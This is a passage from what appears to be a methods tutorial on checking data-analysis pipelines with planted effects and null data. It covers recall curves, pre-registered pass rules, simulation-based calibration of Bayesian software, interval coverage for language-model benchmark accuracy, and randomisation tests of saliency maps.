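The repaired null keeps each persona's additive prediction and flips only the signs of the residuals. The 1-point excess then appears in the null datasets too, so it no longer looks remarkable. The test is still approximate. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, explain that it would be exact if the analyst knew the main effects. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, which makes the residuals slightly dependent on one another. This approximation is a good reason to measure the false positive rate by simulation, as the audit did.

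Shuffling is the right choice when the question is whether any association exists. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) look for properties of a test question, such as its length, that go with a higher error rate in a language model. Their method sets its threshold from randomly shuffled copies of the properties. To test it, they shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so any pattern the method confirmed was false. In the hardest of their three settings, it confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.4% of the runs on shuffled errors with 100 copies, and in 3.7% with 1,000.

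Data that an experimenter believes to contain no effect may contain one. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, compared methods for finding genes that are more active in one tissue than another. For one test, they created genes with no real difference between the tissues by swapping values between samples at random. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, objected that most of the methods then normalised the data, which adjusts each sample for its total count. This adjustment greatly inflates a large value swapped into a sample with a small total, so the procedure itself created differences. The Wilcoxon test, which Li and colleagues recommended, had looked better partly because they ran it on data without normalisation. When run on the same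 normalised data as the other methods, it also made too many false discoveries. When Hejblum and colleagues normalised first and swapped afterwards, the Wilcoxon test and their own method both kept false discoveries to the intended rate on the full dataset. Li and colleagues' *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* kept the original scheme and added data simulated from a statistical model.

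This case complicates the advice to plant early, because null data need to be null at the step where the hypothesis applies, and data that start out null may no longer be null after an intermediate step.

Null data in other fields must preserve other kinds of structure. Neighbouring regions of the brain resemble each other, so *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* requires random maps to keep this resemblance. Without it, two unrelated real maps will seem to match too often. Researchers searching for planets with NASA's Kepler space telescope needed null data with the noise of real stars. A planet causes regular dips in a star's brightness, so they inverted the brightness recordings, as *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) describes. Planets then appear as rises, which the search doesn't detect,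 so any dips it finds are false alarms.

### Recall depends on what the experimenter plants

The repaired version of the common criterion almost never raises a false flag, but it misses two thirds of the planted interactions. Its sensitivity depends on the direction of the interaction. Suppose the Muslim woman in the example differs from the additive prediction by 1.5 points. If this difference is in the same direction as her existing shift, her distance grows from 5 to 6.5 points, and the criterion has a good chance of detecting it. If it is at a right angle to that shift, her distance grows only to √(5² + 1.5²), or about 5.2 points. Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of the same size in the same pair in both directions.

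| Planted size, in standard deviations | Direction | Recall, common criterion (repaired) | Recall, Addis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Outwards | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 | Sideways | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Outwards | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | Sideways | 35% | 97% |

Planting only outward interactions would have made the common criterion look slightly better than the other one. With nine traits, most directions are closer to sideways than to outward, so that experiment would have tested an unusual case.

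Addis can miss effects confined to one item. When the researchers planted an interaction in one of the questionnaire items and analysed the items directly, Addis found 53% of the affected pairs, while a method that runs a separate regression on every item found 97%. Addis measures one distance across all the items, so noise in the unaffected items dilutes a change in a single one. The separate regressions were less precise, however, with a precision of 0.53 against 0.98 for Addis.

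That low precision is surprising, because the rival method raised a false flag in only 3.3% of the null datasets. Spillover is a likely explanation. Rahul and colleagues note that a strong interaction in one pair also disturbs the residuals of other pairs that share one of its identities, and a sensitive method may flag those pairs too. If so, null data alone understate how many false flags a pipeline will raise when a real effect is present.

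Tests of language models as error checkers show the same dependence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) planted mistakes in legal citations and measured how many the models caught. They caught nearly all of the citations that pointed to the wrong case, so a test with only that kind of mistake would have shown almost perfect recall. But when the citation named the right case and the wrong passage, recall on the hardest examples from court opinions was between 36.5% and 60.6%, depending on the model. The models often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic.

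### Recovery curves

A recovery curve shows recall at each planted effect size. It starts near the false positive rate for tiny effects, rises as they grow, and usually levels off. For the pattern of gender identity and orientation, Addis's average recall was 4% at 0.2 standard deviations, 38% at 0.5 and 88% at 1. A single recall figure is one point on this curve, or an average over several points if the planted sizes vary. For example, *Not every gene is special* draws its planted differences from a normal distribution centred on zero, so some are too small for any method to detect and lower the average recall.

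Repantis and colleagues show that testing a method on one large planted effect can be misleading. Their method correctly identified a difficulty they had built into a set of 160 questions, where the model's error rate was 65% on the hard type and 7.5% on the rest. They then simulated smaller differences with the same number of questions. The method confirmed a 5-point difference in 0.9% of 10,000 runs, a 10-point difference in 3.3% and a 15-point difference in 8.7%. The detection rate reached 80% only at a difference of about 36 or 37 points. When the method found no differences in two public benchmarks, they therefore did not conclude that none existed.

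The Kepler team measured its curve on a much larger scale. Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, planted 146,295 simulated planets, one per star, in the calibrated images. The pipeline found 45,281 of them, or 31%. The rate was low because the team had deliberately clustered the signals around the detection threshold, where the curve is steep and takes the most data to measure accurately. For strong signals, recall was 90–95%. It was a little lower for planets with orbits longer than 300 days and for cool stars, so one curve didn't fit every case. Recovered signals had a median measured strength of 0.95 times the planted strength, partly because signals fell between the points of the search grid, as in LIGO's search.

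Christiansen and colleagues repeated the exercise for almost every recent version of the pipeline. The results varied significantly, and the researchers warn against using one version's curve with another version's catalogue.

Recall and precision can both fall near the detection threshold. In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017), the automatic vetting that follows the search passed more than 85% of simulated planets with orbits under 100 days, and over 98% of the catalogue's candidates in that range were not noise. Astronomers look for planets like Earth in orbits of 200 to 500 days around stars roughly like the Sun. For weak signals in that range, the figures were 76.7% and 50.5%, so about half of those candidates are probably noise.

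### Rounded answers

So far the audit's planted data had decimal scores, but the models answered in whole numbers on a four- or five-point scale. Rounding the planted scores to match can create an interaction that the experimenter didn't plant. Suppose a persona's underlying score on an item is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. With only one of the identities, the score of 2.4 rounds down to 2, the same as with neither. With both, it reaches 2.6 and rounds up to 3.

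When Rahul and colleagues rounded their null data, Addis raised a false flag in 20% of the datasets, up from 4.7% without rounding. The per-item regression that had found 97% of the single-item interactions raised false flags in 99.3% of datasets, up from 3.3%. Two other published methods, which the researchers ran only on rounded data, raised false flags in 73% and 97% of datasets. Rounding also reduced Addis's recall of five random pairs planted at one standard deviation, from about 56% to 29%.

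Rounding had put small interactions into data that were supposed to have none, and Addis correctly detected some of them. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but replaced the underlying averages with ones that added exactly, the rate of false flags returned to 4.7% over 2,600 datasets. The flags caused by rounding count as false only if the audit is about some smoother opinion behind a model's answers, rather than the answers themselves. Either way, real audits use rounded answers, so a single flagged pair needs confirmation from a method designed for ordered categories, as the researchers advise.

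### Deciding before the first run

An experimenter should plant effects of about the size the real experiment might find. The 84% recall in the audit is for interactions of one standard deviation. In the models' real answers, the three interactions that turned up almost everywhere measured roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the trait scores. In the direction experiment, Addis found between 38% and 53% of interactions planted at 0.4, so it could easily have missed others of that size. It also helps to plant one effect well below the expected size and one well above it. If the pipeline misses even the large one, something is broken, and if it finds the small one, the experiment may be able to detect smaller effects than planned.

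The team should write down the rule for passing before anyone sees a result. For the refusal experiment, the rule could require 500 null runs and 500 runs with a planted difference of 4 points, each with 1,000 prompts per model. The pipeline passes if it raises between 16 and 34 false alarms in the null runs and its average estimate of the planted difference is between 3.8 and 4.2 points. These limits are about two standard errors either side of the values expected from a correct pipeline. A join that swaps 5% of the labels is too small a fault to notice in one run, but it would lower the average estimate to 3.6 points, and the pipeline would fail. A correct pipeline will fail on false alarms about one time in twenty, so the rule should specify what happens after a failure, such as one fresh batch of runs with the same limits.

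If the scoring rule is vague, researchers can choose what counts as a false alarm after seeing the results. Rahul and colleagues' preregistered analysis plan counted every flag on data with nothing planted as false, which gives Addis an error rate of 40% on rounded answers. The 20% figure excludes flags on pairs where rounding alone creates an interaction big enough to detect, about three per dataset. Rahul and colleagues set the cutoff for "big enough" in their code before the runs but not in the plan, and a looser cutoff would have given 12.7%. They report all three figures.

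The rule should also set the number of runs, because an experimenter who can add runs until the result looks good will eventually get a good one. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that flexible choices can make any method look superior, and it derives its number of runs from a small pilot. The worst-case variance of its error measure, estimated from the pilot, was 0.2 per test case. With 10,000 test cases per run, a target standard error of 0.0001 required 0.2/(10,000 × 0.0001²), or 2,000 runs. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) also fixed its numbers from a pilot, and did not redraw any simulated dataset, even one in which no patient had the outcome under study.

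Some planted cases should stay hidden while the experimenter tunes the pipeline. Astronomers did this in a contest on measuring time delays between images of a distant quasar. A galaxy in between bends the quasar's light along several paths, so the same flicker appears later in one image than in another. An "Evil" team simulated several thousand pairs of light curves and kept the true delays secret, and "Good" teams tried to recover them. *Next Generation Strong Lensing Time Delay Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (2014), by one of the competing teams, says the organisers proposed the scoring criteria in advance. According to *Strong Lens Time Delay Challenge* (2014), they also withheld the answers to the practice round until the main round had closed, in case the answers revealed how the data were made. Teams could ask for their scores, rounded to two significant digits, to help them find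 coding errors. They could then resubmit, but only entries made before any feedback counted as blind. *Time Delay Lens Modelling Challenge* (2020) reports that the contest showed delays could be measured to within 3% precision and 1% accuracy. That paper used the same arrangement for the next step of the analysis.

Null data need the same protection. The Kepler team tuned the thresholds of its automatic vetting on its inverted recordings and on scrambled ones. Thresholds chosen to reject one set of false alarms will tend to do worse on a new set, so a false positive rate measured on the tuning data is likely to be too low. In the refusal experiment, a colleague could prepare two batches of planted and null answers, with different wordings of refusal, and give the experimenter only one. The experimenter would open the second batch once, after the last change to the code. If the pipeline fails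 on it and the experimenter fixes the pipeline, the second batch has become tuning data and the next check needs a new one.

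## Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses many planted values to check both the centre and the width of the distributions that Bayesian software reports. A pipeline that reports a single number passes a planted test if that number is close enough to the planted value, but a distribution of plausible values can have the right centre and still be too wide or too narrow.

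A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. In the refusal experiment, the prior for a model's refusal rate might give equal weight to every value from 0 to 100%. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the rate. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution of the rate given the data:

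posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model refuses 200 of 1,000 prompts, 95% of the posterior probability for its refusal rate lies between roughly 18% and 23%.

That posterior has an exact formula, but the posteriors of most research models don't. For those models, software approximates the posterior with draws, which are random values that should follow it. If the code contains a mistake or the algorithm doesn't suit the model, the draws follow some other distribution, though they may look fine.

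### Why one planted value misleads

The simple fake-data check plants one value and tests whether the fit recovers it. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can mislead. In its example, the unknown mean μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the single observation y is normal around μ with variance 1. Suppose the experimenter plants μ = 0 and the simulation produces y = 2.1. An observation at least that far from zero turns up about once in 28 runs.

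The two variances are equal, so the posterior mean is 1.05, halfway between the prior mean and the observation. The posterior variance is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71. The 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and does not contain the planted value.

Suppose a bug sets both variances to 10. The posterior mean is still 1.05, but the standard deviation is 2.24, and the 80% interval runs from −1.82 to 3.92. This interval contains the planted value, so the experimenter would accept the faulty program and reject the correct one.

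Repeating the simulation with the same planted value doesn't solve the problem. The prior pulls every estimate towards 0, so the correct program's 80% interval contains μ 93% of the time if μ is always 0, but only 43% of the time if μ is always 2. Neither figure indicates a bug. Gelman acknowledges in his blog post *Simulation-based calibration* that a check at one fixed value supports no general statement about calibration, even when the computation is perfect.

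The 80% refers to average coverage over values drawn from the prior. On that average, the correct program's intervals contain the planted value in exactly 80% of runs. The faulty program's intervals miss it only about once in 20,000 runs, which shows that they are much too wide.

### Ranking the planted value

SBC therefore draws every planted value from the prior. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
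2. Simulate a dataset from the model, using that value.
3. Run the software on the dataset and take L draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than the planted value. This count is the planted value's rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat all of this N times, and plot a histogram of the N ranks.

A model with several parameters has one histogram per parameter. The chapter *Simulation-based calibration* in the user's guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian analysis, has a small example with L = 4 posterior draws. The planted mean is 1.01, and the draws are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of them are smaller than 1.01, so the rank is 2.

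If everything is correct, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. The proof starts from two ways of writing the probability of a planted value together with its dataset:

prior(μ) × likelihood(y given μ) = marginal(y) × posterior(μ given y)

Here marginal(y) is the probability of the dataset, averaged over the prior. The left-hand side describes steps 1 and 2. The right-hand side describes drawing a dataset from marginal(y) first, then drawing μ from the correct posterior for that dataset. Both procedures produce the same pairs equally often, so given the dataset, the planted value is a draw from the correct posterior.

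If the software works, its L draws come from that posterior too, so the planted value and the L draws are L + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The planted value therefore has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank, from smallest to largest. This is true for every dataset, so it is also true on average over datasets.

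Talts and colleagues reach the same result by integration. If p is the posterior probability of a value below the planted one, the rank follows a binomial distribution with L trials and success probability p. Over many runs p is uniform between 0 and 1, so

P(rank = r) = ∫₀¹ [L!/(r!(L − r)!)] pʳ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ʳ dp = 1/(L + 1)

*Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) presents the argument as a game in which a player tries to pick out the true value after it has been mixed into a set of posterior draws. If the posterior is correct, no strategy does better than random guessing.

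Uniform ranks also mean that intervals have the right coverage, the share of runs in which an interval contains the planted value. For example, when L = 9, the interval from the smallest draw to the largest misses the planted value only when the rank is 0 or 9, so it contains the value in 8 runs out of 10.

### Reading the histogram

When the histogram isn't flat, its shape gives a clue to the fault.

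| Shape | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Hump in the middle (∩) | The computed posteriors are too wide |
| High at both ends (∪) | The computed posteriors are too narrow |
| Too many high ranks | The draws are too low |
| Too many low ranks | The draws are too high |
| Spikes at the two extreme ranks | Successive draws resemble each other |

When both variances are set to 10, the program's rank histogram has a tall hump, with 97% of the ranks in the middle half of the range instead of 50%. Talts and colleagues produced the opposite shape by planting regression slopes from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a prior standard deviation of 1. The fitted posteriors were too narrow, so the ranks of the planted slopes clustered at both ends.

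Chance makes the bars uneven even when nothing is wrong. In most of their tests, Talts and colleagues used 10,000 runs with 100 draws each. Each of the 101 possible ranks should then occur about 99 times. Each count has a 99% chance of falling between about 74 and 125, so roughly one bar in the histogram will fall outside that range. When there are fewer runs, they recommend merging neighbouring ranks until each bar has about 20 runs.

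Small faults can leave every bar of the histogram inside the band. In one test, Talts and colleagues used INLA, a fast approximation, to map the prevalence of HIV in Kenya, with only 1,000 runs. Every bar stayed within its limits, but a plot of the cumulative counts showed slightly too many low ranks. They judged the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country with 0.1%, where the survey would find too few cases.

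Gelman has a more basic objection to treating SBC as a yes-or-no test. Most Bayesian software is approximate, so its ranks are never exactly uniform, and the test will reject it given enough runs. He would prefer to measure how far off the software is.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), including Gelman, partly do this in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. In each run, they divide the estimate's error by its stated uncertainty, as Gelman had suggested. Over many runs, the results should have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is larger, the posteriors are too narrow and can be widened by that factor.

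When Cai and colleagues deliberately made a correct posterior three times too narrow, their method gave a widening factor of 3.08. They then tried a fast approximation on a textbook model of an intervention in eight schools. The method gave a factor of 2.48, and after widening, the 95% intervals contained the planted value 95.8% of the time. Doubling the width would not have been enough, because the approximate posteriors were also off-centre. Widening made the stated uncertainty accurate on average but left the estimates off-centre.

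### The check that rejected correct software

SBC had a bug for more than ten years. The idea goes back to Samantha Cook's doctoral thesis and the 2006 paper by Cook, Gelman and Rubin. Their version recorded the fraction of posterior draws below the planted value, converted each fraction to a z-score using the normal distribution, and tested whether the squared z-scores were too large overall.

That works if the fractions vary continuously between 0 and 1. But with L draws, a fraction can take only L + 1 values, including 0 and 1, whose z-scores are infinite. In a correct analysis, the planted value falls below or above all the draws with probability 2/(L + 1). With 100 draws per run and 100 runs, the chance of at least one infinite score is 86%. With 1,000 draws per run, it is still 18%.

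The second fault was autocorrelation. Most Bayesian software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes each draw by taking a step from the previous one, so neighbouring draws tend to be similar. The proof that the ranks are uniform assumes independent draws. In the extreme case, if all L draws are the same number, the rank can only be 0 or L, even if that number is a valid draw from the posterior.

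Gelman published a correction in 2017. In 2018, Talts and colleagues ran the old procedure on a simple linear regression in Stan, which is known to be extremely accurate for such models. This was in effect a null run of the check itself, since there was no fault to find. The old procedure still showed large departures from uniformity, while the repaired version showed none.

The repair has two parts. It compares whole-number ranks with a discrete uniform distribution, so no rank has an infinite score. It also thins the chain, keeping only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent. To decide how many to keep, analysts use the effective sample size:

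effective sample size = number of draws / (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations at every distance)

For example, if the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring draws, 0.81 between draws two steps apart, and so on, the correlations add up to 9. Every 19 draws from the chain are then equivalent to one independent draw, so getting the equivalent of 100 independent draws takes 1,900. If the histogram is still uneven after thinning, Talts and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the chain isn't exploring the posterior properly.

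Simulation-based calibration already takes a lot of computation, because the analyst has to fit the model N times before touching the real data, and thinning adds more. The fits are independent, so many computers can share them, and Talts and colleagues needed at most a few hours on a cluster for any of their examples. Gelman points out that fewer fits can be enough when a model has a separate parameter for each of many groups, because a single simulated dataset then contains many planted values, although the result may depend on the settings that all the groups share.

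### Software that ignores the data

Software that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will pass simulation-based calibration. The planted value also came from the prior, so it and the L draws all come from the same distribution, and the ranks are uniform.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, explain how the errors cancel. When the data are high, the planted value was probably high too, so it ranks above most of the prior draws. When the data are low, it ranks below most of them. The rank histogram for each half of the runs is badly skewed, but the two halves add up to a flat histogram.

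Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can detect this fault if the analyst ranks the joint likelihood as well as the parameters. Several earlier papers had concluded that it never could, but that limitation came from ranking only the parameters. The joint likelihood is the probability of the whole dataset under a candidate value. In each run, the analyst computes it for the planted value and for each of the software's draws, then counts how many draws have a lower likelihood than the planted value.

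If the software is correct, the proof works as before, because the planted value and the draws are exchangeable given the dataset, and so are their likelihoods. If the software returns the prior, the planted value tends to fit the data better than the draws, because it generated the data. In the model with one observation and both variances equal to 1, a draw from the prior fits worse than the planted value about 70% of the time, compared with exactly half the time for a draw from the correct posterior. The likelihood ranks therefore cluster at the high end, and the errors no longer cancel.

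Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. When the software returned the prior, the ranks of the means looked fine, but the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of runs. When the software ignored only the first observation, detection took about 20 runs. With 20 observations and one ignored, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 runs. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the fault much sooner, but an analyst would have to suspect that observation before checking it.

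The joint likelihood also helps when each parameter has the right distribution but the relationship between them is wrong. In another test, the software drew the two means independently although the correct posterior tied them closely together. Ranking each mean separately did not reveal the error, but ranking the likelihood, the difference between the means or their product did. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), on how language models make decisions, found the ranks of its parameters consistent with uniformity in 999 simulations. It does not claim that its joint posterior is right, because those ranks do not test how the parameters are related.

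Some errors are easier to detect with quantities other than the likelihood. Modrák and colleagues adapted one example from a Stan forum discussion about how to sample a set of proportions in increasing order. One proposed formula for how a change of variables stretches the space had an exponent that was one too small. The resulting bias was mild enough that an informal check would probably have missed it. Checks on the smallest proportion and the prior density revealed it within a few hundred runs, but checks on the likelihood took far longer because the error concerned the prior.

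Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one will, in principle, always expose a wrong posterior, but calculating it requires the correct posterior. In practice, they recommend ranking every parameter, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter to the research question. Adding many more raises the chance of a false alarm.

Modrák and colleagues also show that SBC differs from a check it is often confused with, which pools the posterior draws from all runs and compares them with the prior. Correct software recovers the prior in this comparison, but they construct faulty posteriors that pass it and fail SBC, and others that do the reverse. ArviZ's *Simulation-based calibration checking*, a guide to Python tools for the method, for example, describes the last step of SBC as comparing the posterior with the prior, which it should recover.

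### A wrong model can pass

SBC compares software with a model and does not use the real data. The Stan guide shows why this matters by simulating data from a Student-t distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, and fitting a model that assumes normal data. The ranks of the mean look uniform, but those of the scale parameter are far too low, because the fit increases the scale to accommodate the extreme values.

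The check fails there only because the generator and the fitted model differ. If the generator had also been normal, as in an inverse crime, both histograms would be flat, whatever the real data looked like. To test the model itself, Talts and colleagues recommend a separate check that compares data simulated from the fitted model with the real data.

SBC does catch a mistake that occurs in only one of the two programs, and the guide contains such a mistake. The text for its passing example describes normal data, but the printed program simulates Student-t data, as in the failing example. If run as printed, the program would fail the test.

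### Checking near the observed data

Analysts often choose a very broad prior, so most of the simulated datasets look nothing like the real one. Averaging over all the simulations may then hide a fault that affects only datasets like the real one. The check may also fail because of a fault that doesn't matter, since it affects only implausible datasets.

In his post, Gelman suggested drawing the planted values from the posterior for the real data, simulating new data from them, and fitting the model to the new data. He doubted that the usual coverage would hold, and Cai and colleagues showed that it does not.

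In the model with one observation of 2.1, the posterior mean is 1.05, so the planted values and the new observations both average 1.05. But the new fit starts from the original prior, which again pulls the estimate halfway to 0, so the estimates average about 0.53. The planted values therefore rank too high even though the computation is exact, and changing the software to correct the ranks would make it worse.

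Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, avoid this by fitting the model to the original and new data together. In the example, the combined estimate averages the prior mean of 0, the original observation of 2.1 and a new observation whose mean is 1.05. This gives 3.15/3, or 1.05 on average, which matches the planted values. The posterior for the real data now serves as the prior, so the exchangeability argument applies again.

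Säilynoja and colleagues tested SBC conditioned on a specific dataset, using a model of 50 groups with five observations each that has two mathematically equivalent forms. Ordinary SBC detected no problem with either form after 500 runs. When they conditioned on a dataset with large differences between the groups, one form failed, and the other failed when the differences were small and the observations noisy. Stan's built-in warnings also flagged these problems, but didn't show the direction or size of the errors.

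In the second example, by contrast, a model of hare and lynx populations failed ordinary SBC but passed SBC conditional on fur-trade records from 1900 to 1920. It failed the ordinary version partly because its prior allowed combinations of birth and death rates that made the fitting unstable. The conditional version was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 runs, compared with 6.5 hours for 250 ordinary runs.

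A pass applies only to datasets near the observed one and to the quantities ranked. The combined dataset is twice as large as the original, which may make fitting easier or harder. If this is a concern, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data for the first fit.

### Neural posterior estimators

Repeated fits take very little computation when a neural network does the fitting. A neural posterior estimator trains on simulated pairs of parameters and datasets, and then produces posterior draws for a new dataset in well under a second, so hundreds of SBC runs take a few seconds. *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (2026) similarly reduces computation by using a single trained approximation for every run, so most of the remaining computation goes into simulating the data.

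These networks also need the check more than MCMC does, because they have nothing comparable to its convergence warnings. The test data also have to be new to the network. *Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows* (2026) sets aside simulations that influenced neither the training nor the choice of when to stop it, and takes 2,048 draws for each.

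A network that has learned nothing may return the prior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that such a network would pass any joint calibration test. That is true of tests that rank only parameters. Ranking the likelihood can reveal the failure, but this is often impossible because researchers tend to use these networks when they can simulate data but can't calculate the likelihood. They can instead rank other quantities that involve the data. In a model of an unknown mean, for instance, they can rank the parameter multiplied by the average of the data. This reverses the order of the ranks when the average is negative, so the errors from runs with positive and negative averages add up instead of cancelling.

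Another way to supplement SBC is to check all the parameters at once. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) does this with TARP, which picks random reference points in parameter space and measures how often regions around them contain the true values. Its network passed both TARP and SBC, with a barely noticeable tendency towards overconfidence.

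Checks of rank uniformity and joint coverage can favor different estimators. *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026) tests networks on datasets five times larger than any in their training. The two estimators with the most uniform ranks had joint 95% regions that contained the true values less than 95% of the time, while a third estimator had better joint coverage but less uniform ranks.

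SBC averages over simulated datasets, so it can also miss a failure on the real one. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks on two models of human decision-making that combine reaction times with brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary SBC, but conditional on either of two real datasets, the second was badly wrong about the average time people take to process what they see. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes other checks for a single dataset, but warns that they can introduce errors of their own, for example when a network used for the check is not fully trained.

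### Coverage for any pipeline

An experimenter can also test the intervals from a pipeline that isn't Bayesian by planting an effect many times, computing a 95% interval each time, and counting how many intervals contain the planted value. The proportion should be close to 95%, within the sampling error expected for that number of runs.

In the refusal experiment, interval coverage detects two bugs. The faulty join that outputs every answer four times halves the standard error, so the 95% intervals contain the planted difference only 67% of the time. The join that swaps a quarter of the labels leaves the intervals about the right width but puts them in the wrong place. With this second bug, coverage stays at 95% when the planted difference is zero, but falls to 81% at 4 points and 27% at 10 points. The experimenter therefore has to vary the planted value, as in SBC, but doesn't need a prior.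 Coverage at each size is more informative than the average across sizes.

Coverage can also expose a bad formula in a pipeline whose code is correct. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual error bars for a language model's accuracy on a benchmark. With a measured accuracy p on n questions, the standard 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

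The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), under which averages of many observations are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 100 true accuracies and 200 datasets for each, at four sizes from 3 to 100 questions. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller benchmarks. If a model answers every question correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

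Bayesian intervals did well in this test, but the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same flat prior that the intervals assume, so the theorem behind SBC guarantees their coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran the test with other priors. The Wilson interval, an older formula that needs no prior, did well too. It acts roughly as if the data contained four extra answers, two right and two wrong, which keeps it from shrinking to zero width.

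The same problem affects recall, the share of planted effects that a pipeline finds. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared intervals for recall and related measures when researchers use language models to classify texts. The least accurate intervals came from the standard formula and the basic bootstrap, which recomputes the measure on random resamples of the data.

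Suppose a scorer detects 95% of refusals and the experimenter plants 20. The scorer will find all 20 in about 36% of runs, and in those runs the standard interval for recall contains only 100%. Across all runs, the standard interval contains the true recall in only 64%, while the Wilson interval contains it in 92%.

Both studies found further problems with related observations, because several questions about one passage, or several texts by one author, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the usual correction for such clusters gave intervals with too little coverage on small benchmarks. A simulation that generates every answer independently would not reveal this problem, so the planted data need the same clusters as the real data.

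An interval can have good coverage without being useful. A program could ignore the data, report a difference "between −100 and 100 points" in 95% of runs and an impossible value in the rest, and have exactly 95% coverage. So Bowyer and colleagues also measured the average width of each kind of interval. On their simulated benchmarks, the standard intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

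## Randomised models and labels as tests of explanations

An experimenter can check an estimate against a planted value, but an explanation of a neural network's decision usually has no known right answer. If a tool reports that a classifier recognised a dog by its ears, no one can look up whether that is true. In a randomisation test, the experimenter destroys what the classifier learned, by replacing its weights with random numbers or training it on shuffled labels, and runs the tool again. If the tool still picks out the ears, its first result was weak evidence about what the classifier had learned.

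### Gradients and guided backpropagation

A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of an input supposedly mattered to a model's output. An image classifier computes a score for every class it knows, and the simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of these scores:

value at a pixel = ∂(class score)/∂(brightness of the pixel)

If the value is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A negative value means that brightening the pixel lowers the score. A computer finds all the values in one backward pass, which starts at the class score and works down through the layers, multiplying by their weights.

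Most of these classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the backward pass, an ordinary gradient goes unchanged through the units that were active and stops at the others. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal wherever it is negative. The resulting maps have crisp outlines, while gradient maps look speckled.

The extra rule can make a map much less sensitive to the weights in the layers above. Suppose 100 active ReLU units all respond to the same edge, each with a weight of +1 on the pixel to its left and −1 on the pixel to its right. Each unit contributes to the class score through its own weight, v. The gradient at the left pixel is the sum of the 100 values of v. If an experimenter redraws these values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10,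 so the pixel may be positive, negative or near zero. Guided backpropagation adds only the positive values of v, and their sum averages about 40 with a standard deviation of about 6. Almost any random weights therefore produce the same edge at nearly the same strength.

GradCAM produces a coarser map. It takes the activation patterns in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from blank.

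### Scrambling the weights or the labels

In 2018, a group that included researchers at Google Brain introduced two randomisation tests for saliency maps. One scrambles the weights:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
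4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant randomises a single layer and leaves all the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

The other test scrambles the labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2.
2. Train a network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it can do only by memorising them.
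3. Compute maps for new images with this network and with one trained on the correct labels, and compare them.

A network with random weights is unlike any network people use. Training on shuffled labels does shape a network's weights, but the network then classifies new images no better than chance.

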